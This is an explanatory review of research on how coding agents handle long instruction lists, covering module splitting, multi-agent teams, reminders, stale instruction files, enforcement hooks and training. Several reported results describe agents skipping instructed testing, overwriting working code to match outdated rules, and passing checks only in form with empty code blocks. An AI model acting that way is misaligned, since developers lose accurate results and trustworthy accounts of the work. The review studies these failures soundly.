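None of the available experiments isolates the effect of the number of constraints per module. When a developer splits up a system, each module gets fewer rules, but also a smaller task, a shorter history and less information about the rest of the work. To separate these effects for a set of 40 rules, for example, researchers would need to compare three setups: one agent with all 40 rules, four modules with all 40 each, and four modules with ten each. The difference between the last two would show the effect of the shorter lists. The closest result for coding agents is from *TellOnce*, where removing irrelevant rules without dividing the work slightly reduced violations.

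Experiments comparing whole systems with divided ones have mixed results. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) combined the roles in each of three teams of GPT-4o mini agents into a single call. For school mathematics, for example, one agent had split up the problem, another had solved it and a third had verified the answer. The single call did all three in labelled parts of one response.

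Accuracy changed little, from 94% to 92% on mathematics and from 84% to 88% on questions that required several facts. Both versions scored 100% on a coding test, but it checked only for valid syntax. The single call used 54% fewer tokens on average. Three or four roles evidently fit into one prompt with little loss of accuracy, though any effect from the number of instructions would be small with so few.

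*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), by contrast, suggests that dividing the work helps. On coding and debugging tasks, one agent with every tool and all the memory succeeded in 2 of 60 trials. Dividing the tools at random between two agents produced a large gain, and dividing them by role did better still. Since even a random split helped, the single agent may simply have had too much in its prompt. But a filter also redacted some text from the two agents' prompts and not from the single agent's, so the division was not the only difference.

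*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, which covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design. It used nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of the four team designs, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. In the others, agents debated each other, worked under an orchestrator (an agent that assigns and coordinates the work), or did both. All the teams had the same tools and the same total computing budget as a single agent.

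| Task | Single agent's success | Change with a team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the differences to how easily each task divides. In the financial task, one agent could study the news while others read company filings or assessed a company's operations. The Minecraft task needed a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

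On software repair, every team design did worse than the single agent. Each combination attempted only 20 tasks, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The total computing budget was fixed, so each member of a team had less to use. The results show that dividing the same amount of computing among a team was usually a poor choice for this task, but not whether extra agents with extra computing would help.

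The researchers suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their results include exceptions. On command-line work, the single agent's success rate was well below that level, yet adding an orchestrator lowered success by 19%. On office tasks it was well above 45%, and one multi-agent design still improved results by 6%. If the general tendency holds, dividing the work will help less as models improve.

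### Two requirements for the same code

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested dividing work between agents on coding tasks with two separate requirements. For instance, a program might have to ignore capitalization when it sorts a list and also offer an option to sort in descending order. Meeting either requirement means changing the same line of code, so two agents can each write a version that is correct for their own requirement but undoes the other's change.

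The researchers built 155 such pairs. In 85 contradictory pairs, the separate solutions clash, although a joint solution exists. In 70 complementary pairs, two pieces of code have to work together through a shared interface, the agreed way for one piece to call the other. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs. Three open models, each in two agent programs, attempted all of them. These are the shares of tasks in which the final code met both requirements:

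| Who does the work | Opus, contradictory | Opus, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| An orchestrator with a sub-agent for each | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

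No form of division beat the single agent. The orchestrator came fairly close with Opus and fell further behind with the open models. However, there were only two requirements, so dividing the work could hardly shorten the list. The test shows the drawbacks of division in a setting where it had little chance to help.

The failures also had different causes. In 92% of the single agent's failed runs, its code did not do what the tests required. When two Opus agents worked at the same time on contradictory pairs, in 58% of the failures each half passed its own tests but the two could not be combined into a working whole. In complementary pairs, the halves often disagreed about a name or the form of the data.

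This exposes a weakness in the 40-constraint example, which assumed that a checker for each module could find every failure. The combined work has to be checked as well. When Mediratta and colleagues let each parallel agent debug its code against the hidden tests for its own requirement, joint success on contradictory pairs was only 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent with both sets of tests.

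Opus's success rate on contradictory pairs rose only a little, from 16% to between 20% and 32%, when the agents knew about each other or could exchange messages. It reached 56% when each agent also received the other's requirement word for word. Missing information therefore caused many of the failures, but supplying it gives each agent back the text that dividing the work had removed.

Having agents work in turn avoids some of these clashes, but the second agent may undo the first one's work. On contradictory tasks, it overwrote a substantial part of that work in 23% of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. They often compared those edits with their own requirement, treated them as mistaken attempts, and replaced them.

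An earlier test, *CooperBench* (2026), found a similar penalty. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that built both features. *AECP* (2026) summarises the three causes *CooperBench* identified: an agent ignores its partner's plans, an agent fails to make a change it promised, or the two never exchange the information they need for a joint decision.

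### Rules that fall between two modules

A constraint can also fail because the division splits it between modules. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, had teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents write an eight-step invoice calculation. With two or four agents, nine of ten runs passed every test. With eight agents, each responsible for one step, all ten runs failed because of rounding.

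The tax agent had an instruction to pass the figure on unrounded, and the final invoice agent had the other half of the rule, which was to round everything once, at the end. In the smaller teams, a single agent handled both steps and could reconcile the two instructions. All ten of the larger teams discussed rounding without settling it.

Teams of 16 agents passed in all 20 runs of a different 16-step calculation, so the number of agents was not in itself the problem. Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface needs an owner. Naming one agent as coordinator did not give the interfaces owners, and on another task, teams with and without a named coordinator succeeded about equally often. A developer who splits an instruction file would therefore do better to keep related rules together than to aim for modules of equal size.

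Putting two conflicting rules in separate modules doesn't remove the conflict either, if both modules contribute to the same result. In one version of the experiment, two agents held different rules about whether an order for zero items was valid. Teams of two failed 37% of those runs. A single agent with both rules in its prompt would have had a chance to notice the contradiction immediately.

Other constraints cover the whole system, such as a limit on how long a page takes to load or a ban on circular dependencies. Every module can appear to comply with these while the complete program does not. The usual response is to remove such rules from the prompts and enforce them with ordinary software. In the 40-constraint example, if software enforced the eight shared rules perfectly, each module would have only eight other constraints to meet, and joint compliance without retries would rise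 from 0.4% to 24%.

### Facts that disappear at a hand-off

A module can also have the right rule but lack the fact that triggers it. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, simulated a bank analyst who checks new customers under ten rules. Every component received all ten rules, and only the division of the work changed. In one version, a single agent handled the case. In another, the work was split into intake, research and decision stages, and each stage passed only a summary to the next. In the third, an orchestrator relied on reports from sub-agents.

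The researchers counted how often a fact that mattered for a rule went missing between the component that discovered it and the one that had to act. These are the results for facts that had to cross two boundaries:

| Model | Three stages | Orchestrator and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9 of 16 lost | 22 of 26 lost |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 of 30 lost | 1 of 18 lost |

A single agent can't lose facts in this way, because it has no hand-offs. The losses led to both missed checks and needless reports. When a summary left out a company's hidden owner, nobody screened that person. When it left out evidence that a customer merely shared a name with a politically exposed person, the next component reported the customer.

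These counts are small and come from one kind of work. Only 8 of 596 runs met all of the study's standards, so neither model could do the job reliably even without hand-offs. The gap between the two models suggests that better models may lose much less. Li and Wang propose fixed forms that specify what a summary must contain, but did not test them.

With Qwen, their orchestrator found relevant facts in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent, perhaps because it asked its sub-agents more specific questions. But dividing the work also made the system more likely to lose information after finding it.

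### Finding the right instructions

Folder files and skills avoid most hand-offs, since one agent keeps the whole history. However, the agent may never load the rule it needs. Using 60 skills replaces a long list of rules with a list of 60 descriptions that the agent has to choose from.

Li tested this choice with libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Models usually chose correctly until the library reached a certain size, and then accuracy dropped sharply. Similar skill descriptions contributed more to errors than library size alone. Choosing a broad category first and then a skill within it reduced the problem. A developer who splits one file into many small skills should make their descriptions easy to tell apart.

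Earlier results also give reason for caution. Agents rarely opened a separate policy file without a reminder. When a rule in a skill description conflicted with one in a project file, they usually followed the project file. Khatri's small study detected no benefit from looking up topics on demand.

Developers who have split their instruction files are more positive. In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI engineer Lopopolo (2026) describes a product for which Codex wrote all the code, about a million lines in five months. The team first tried one large AGENTS.md, but it crowded out the task and the relevant documents, and the agent either missed important constraints or concentrated on the wrong ones. The rules also went out of date, and neither agents nor people could easily tell which still applied.

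The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents. The file points to a folder of documents on design, security, reliability and other subjects, and the agent opens the ones it needs. Automated checks confirm that the documents are current and linked to each other, and another agent regularly looks for outdated text. The team put rules for the whole system into linters, programs that inspect code automatically, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the fault.

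This is a substantial project, so the arrangement can work. But Lopopolo reports no comparison between the old file and the new one, and the team improved its tests, tools and documents over the same period. The gain could have come from the shorter file, the removal of outdated rules, the linters or all of these. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

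The software company Software Mansion gives similar advice in its guide *Harness engineering*, which is to move parts of AGENTS.md into skills or a documents folder as the file grows. Anthropic says Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start and lets the agent find other files as it works. Anthropic acknowledges that searching during a task is slower than having the information ready, and that an agent without good guidance can waste its context on dead ends.

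Splitting the instructions also creates maintenance work. ras-commander's *Multi-Harness Agent Contract* (2026) describes how one software project organizes its rules for Claude Code and Codex. Shared rules go in a hierarchy of AGENTS.md files, while separate files hold Claude's notes, rules and roles and Codex's skills. The project's developers wrote a formal design document to keep the two sets of instructions consistent. If someone updates a rule in one file but not its copy in another, the split has created a new conflict.

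### What division costs

Teams of agents usually use more compute than a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that their teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Teams whose agents worked separately needed the fewest, and the team with both an orchestrator and direct discussion between agents needed the most.

The number of tokens agents write depends on how they share information. Destefanis and Aste found that requiring eight agents to communicate through shared files cut output tokens by about 42% on a task in which no agent had the whole specification, because an agent could write something once for all the others. On a task organized as a chain of steps, where agents already passed their work through files, the same requirement raised output tokens by about 10%.

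Dividing the work can raise or lower the cost, depending on the model. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues with Opus, an orchestrator with sub-agents cost 58% more than a single agent on contradictory tasks and 18% more on complementary ones. With the open models, it cost about a third less on contradictory tasks and nearly half as much on complementary ones, but it also succeeded less often.

Retries and checks add computation. In the 40-constraint example, allowing three tries raises the average number of module runs from 4 to about 6.4, not counting the checks. Checking each constraint with a separate model call would add 40 calls for each complete pass.

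A separate checker for each constraint may be unnecessary. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a model judge that assessed one criterion per call with the same judge assessing the whole list at once. Across all but one of the test sets, the whole-list version was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points worse to 0.8 better. The judge marked material such as chemistry answers, so the result may not carry over to code, but it suggests trying one checker for a group of constraints before using a separate one for each.

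## What else helps an agent keep a long list of constraints?

A developer can also keep one agent with one list and try to make the list easier to follow. Some remedies reword the prompt or give the model another attempt. Others use ordinary software to enforce certain rules, so the decision isn't left to the model. Companies that train models can also train them to follow long lists better.

### Rewriting the list

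Anand and Chattaraj, who mapped conflicts between pairs of instructions, also tested an automatic rewrite called an instruction compiler. In a single call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorts the instructions by type, merges those that overlap, and adds a note on which takes priority when two conflict. It must not add or remove any constraint. The result is a numbered checklist that starts with instructions on reasoning and ends with those on format, followed by a reminder to verify every item. A developer runs the compiler once per list and reuses the result.

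On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised compliance (the share of instructions followed) by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compliance fell by 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could easily be chance (95% interval: −4.7 to +2.2).

The rewritten prompt is also longer and in a different order, and either change might have caused the gain. Anand and Chattaraj therefore tested a version of the original list padded with extra text, and another that only sorted the instructions by type. These are the shares of instructions followed when there were 20:

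| Version of the list | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Padded | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Sorted | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| Compiled | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |

Padding and sorting barely helped GPT-5-mini, so its gain came from something else in the rewrite, such as the merging, the priority notes or the closing reminder. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. With Gemini, padding alone produced more than half of the gain. Claude did best with the original list.

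A smaller test on nine models from three companies also found that the largest models gained little or nothing. It used only one run per model, and part of the pattern would appear even if all the models truly gained the same amount, because an unluckily low score on the original list makes a model look weaker and its gain look larger.

GPT-5-mini still broke two thirds of the 20 instructions after the rewrite. Anand and Chattaraj also didn't compare the compiler with a prompt written by a competent person, so a developer with a tidy instruction file may gain less from it.

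### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways to help a model follow the list as it stands, each on three models. The main measure was the smallest number of constraints at which a model satisfied the whole list less than half the time.

Asking the model to plan before writing did not move this threshold. Vasileva compared the planning prompt with one of the same length that didn't ask for a plan. According to the fitted curves, models would keep about 64% of individual constraints in a list of eight with either prompt. Two of the three models always wrote the plan, so they weren't ignoring the request. A larger output allowance did help one model, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five without any planning.

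In the second test, each model had to check and revise its own response. Full compliance rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not improve.

In the third, a model wrote five responses and succeeded if any of them satisfied every constraint. If each response had a 30% chance of doing so and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the time, a gain of 53 points. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick gained at most 22 to 24 points. Their five responses almost always differed in wording but tended to fail on the same prompts.

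Self-correction and retries delayed the threshold by one or two constraints. Neither method told the model which constraint it had broken.

### Reminders at the end of the prompt

A reminder is easy to add, and the first results look impressive. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on prompts that combined one formatting rule with other work, such as arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. The plain prompt included the rule in a writing request, followed by the other work. The reminder prompt put the rule under a heading that called it important, and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance was between 67% and 88% with the plain prompt and between 90% and 100% with the reminder prompt.

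The reminder version also left out the original writing request, so the models had less to do. When the added work was one arithmetic problem, responses averaged 624 tokens in the plain version and 317 in the reminder version. The gain therefore can't be credited to the reminder alone. It also can't support the suggestion in Kutomanov's summary of the experiment that compliance recovers without a lighter workload.

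A second experiment by Mittal makes a fairer comparison because the prompts differed only in the closing reminder. They contained one to five constraints and up to three arithmetic problems. The reminder raised joint compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect varied widely between combinations, with o4-mini gaining about 25 points in one and DeepSeek losing 30 in another. Each combination had only ten prompts, so these extremes may be due to chance.

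The reminder was generic and did not repeat the rules. Epstein and colleagues' test gives stronger support for repeating the rules. However, the rules in that test were scattered over a long chat, while an instruction file already keeps them together.

### Saying which source wins

Some failures occur because the agent's instruction file conflicts with the existing code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files were out of date. For example, one file specified `print` for reporting progress, while all the existing code used a logging library. The agent had to add a feature, which required four or five choices of this kind. Each convention was outdated in some projects and current in others, so a model's own preferences could not bias the results toward the file or the code.

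Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice with one extra sentence and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. In its 80 runs without the sentence, Claude Code mentioned the conflict 79 times but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

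The extra sentence went into the user's personal instruction file. If documentation and code disagreed, the agent was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency. With this instruction, 91.4% of choices matched the code, Codex stopped rewriting old files, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

The added instruction helped here because it settled a conflict between the instruction file and the code. The agents could already write either version, but they had no instruction about which to choose. Xu and Wu attribute the original preference for the file to the way each text reaches the model. Agent programs present the instruction file as instructions and the code as tool output. Companies train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text in a file can't take control of the agent. The new sentence is presented as an instruction, so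 the agent obeys it by following the code. The results fit this explanation, although a direct order to follow the code might well have worked for other reasons.

The sentence could backfire in a project where the file is right and the code is outdated. A team halfway through a move from `print` to logging may have updated its instructions first, and an agent following the sentence would then keep using `print`. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was outdated.

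### Correcting or deleting an outdated line

The developer can also repair the file itself. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three real instructions that named files or folders that had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then fixed 22 bugs in Claude Code with each instruction left alone, removed or corrected, which made 732 runs. The table shows how often the agents used the old path:

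| Outdated instruction | Left alone | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The third instruction did no harm because none of the bugs required the file it named. After the researchers removed the second instruction, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

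The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions, so measuring only task success would have missed the problem. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Deleting the outdated command didn't reduce this number, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. If the agent needs the information, correcting the line is better than deleting it. The agents never corrected the line in any of the 732 runs, though nobody had asked them to.

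Instructions given during a conversation can also become outdated. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model kept following withdrawn requirements in programming tasks, more often when it had more constraints. This stopped when software kept a record of the constraints still in force and gave the model a prepared version of it. The conversations lasted at most eight turns, so the method may work less well in longer sessions.

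### Turning a written rule into a check

An agent can ignore a line in its instruction file, but software outside the model can enforce some instructions by blocking the agent until it follows them.

Linters and tests check the code, and permission checks decide whether the agent may use a tool. A hook is a command the user supplies, which the agent program runs at a fixed point in its loop, whatever the model decides. *YUL* (2026) explains that a hook placed before a tool call can block the call. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the tool's result, and the agent can try again.

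Many products already offer such controls. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), hooks in OpenHands can block tools, require tests or linting, and stop the agent from declaring a task complete. Codex and Claude Code combine hooks with permissions and sandboxing, which limits what the agent can access.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a written rule into an automated check. The contribution rules for SymPy, a mathematics library, limit the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. The researchers split this rule into a condition (the agent creates a commit) and a requirement (the first line has at most 71 characters). Their program finds every commit and counts the characters in its first line. A 41-character line passes, a 93-character line fails, and the rule does not apply if the agent makes no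 commit. The researchers tested each checker on three artificial cases, one for each outcome.

Truong and colleagues used the checkers to grade finished runs, but a developer could put the same test in a hook that runs before each commit. If the agent proposes a 93-character line, the hook blocks the commit and prints, "The first line has 93 characters; the limit is 71." The agent then shortens the line and tries again. Unlike in Vasileva's experiment, the agent gets the reason for the last failure before it retries.

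Once the hook is in place, the developer can remove the rule from the instruction file, which shortens the list. The agent may then learn of the rule only when the hook blocks one of its actions, so a short reminder might still save time.

A check can also fail without anyone noticing. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, the outdated test command found no tests and ended with an error, but the agents had passed its output through another command that shortens text, so the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair tested nothing. A hook that requires passing tests should confirm that some tests ran.

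The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends trying a hook on harmless examples first, including a case that makes it fail. It warns that hooks are more dangerous than written rules because they run automatically.

Nadeau (2026), in *Constrain the Agent, Not the User*, describes using both kinds of constraint to build an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console. For the sound and graphics chips, the agent could compare each new piece of behaviour with an older emulator known to work, and it finished them with little supervision. For some obscure machine code, Nadeau only told the agent to test its interpretations with a debugger. The agent skipped this in places, and Nadeau later found errors in its notes. This is one person's experience with two different jobs, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it.

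### Rules that software can't check

The number of rules that could become checks depends partly on what the software can detect. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) extracted 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of instruction files. A language model judged that 44% of them were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave evidence in the agent's commits. In a sample that a person checked, only 28% met all three conditions. The researchers produced working scripts for 4,123 instructions.

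Their scripts can't check an instruction like "Run the linter", because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it. A hook or a log of the agent's commands can check that. Truong and colleagues inspected such logs as well as the final code, and found that half of all violations happened before the agent prepared its final commit. Across 500 tasks, four models broke 43.1% of the policies that applied.

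Truong and colleagues collected 1,759 policies from the documentation of 12 projects, but even with the logs, only 989 concerned something a program could inspect. After they removed policies that were optional or meant for administrators, 823 remained. Human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of the checkers. The remaining 13% would matter more in a hook than in a study, because a faulty hook can block correct work.

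Rules about judgement are the hardest to convert into automated checks, because no simple program can decide whether a name is clear, a design is too complicated or the agent should have asked a question. A second model can judge whether the agent followed such rules, but it will make some mistakes. DAPLab lists wrong assumptions and superficial fixes among the common failures of coding agents. Several of the remedies it calls enforcement are further instructions, such as having the agent review past misunderstandings and put the lessons at the top of the prompt, and the model may not follow those either.

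A program may also accept a response that follows a rule only in form. In Vasileva's tests, 82% of the responses that passed a check for code blocks contained empty ones. A developer who enforces "add a test for every change" should expect some tests that check nothing.

### Training on longer lists

Training can improve the model itself. Vasileva argues that the only real way to move the threshold is to make the model more reliable on each constraint, and small gains matter a great deal when the list is long. If failures are independent, raising compliance with each constraint from 95% to 99% raises the chance of meeting all 20 constraints from 36% to 82%.

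Developers can train the model on examples with many constraints, as the RECAST project did. Reinforcement learning can go further by rewarding the model only when it satisfies the whole list. If the reward is instead the average score across constraints, a response that breaks one of 20 rules still gets 95% of the full reward, which leaves only a small incentive to fix the last failure.

According to Kutomanov, training with the stricter reward raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each. Even GPT-5, one of the best models in that study, met every criterion in only about 78% of conversations.

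*StateWise* (2026) suggests that models may need separate training to identify the current constraints and to follow them. It describes training models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to track constraints that changed during a conversation. The models learned to list the current constraints almost perfectly, but every version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on worked examples returned to withdrawn constraints about twice as often as before. A later stage of training removed most of these relapses. The training also made the models worse on some other tests of instruction following.

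### Testing an edit before keeping it

Developers run regression tests after each code change to check that everything still works. An instruction file can be tested the same way, by running the same tasks repeatedly before and after each edit, including deletions, and scoring compliance with every rule.

The experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues is a good model for such a test. They ran each version of the instruction file five to seven times per task, always from a fresh copy of the project. They ran the versions side by side so that a change in the service over time would affect all versions equally.

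The test tasks have to give the agent a chance to break the old rules. In Truong and colleagues' study, only about a quarter of a project's policies applied in an average run. Voria and colleagues found that automatic checks tend to report compliance when there is nothing to check. A test of a commit rule therefore needs tasks that end in a commit, and when scoring a rule, the developer should leave out runs in which it did not apply.

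Suppose a developer wants to add a rule about error messages to a file that already has 39 instructions. The developer runs eight tasks five times each with the old file and again with the new one, for 40 runs per file, and records compliance, task success and the number of tool calls.

A test of this size detects only large problems. If a rule applies in every run and the agent kept it 95% of the time before the edit, compliance must drop to about 73% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of the 39 old rules, about two will appear to have changed even if the edit affected none. The developer should repeat the test with fresh runs for any rule that appears to have changed before rejecting the edit.

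When an edit fixes a real failure, the test set should include the task that exposed the failure. The task also shows why the rule exists, so anyone who later doubts the rule can remove it and rerun the task.
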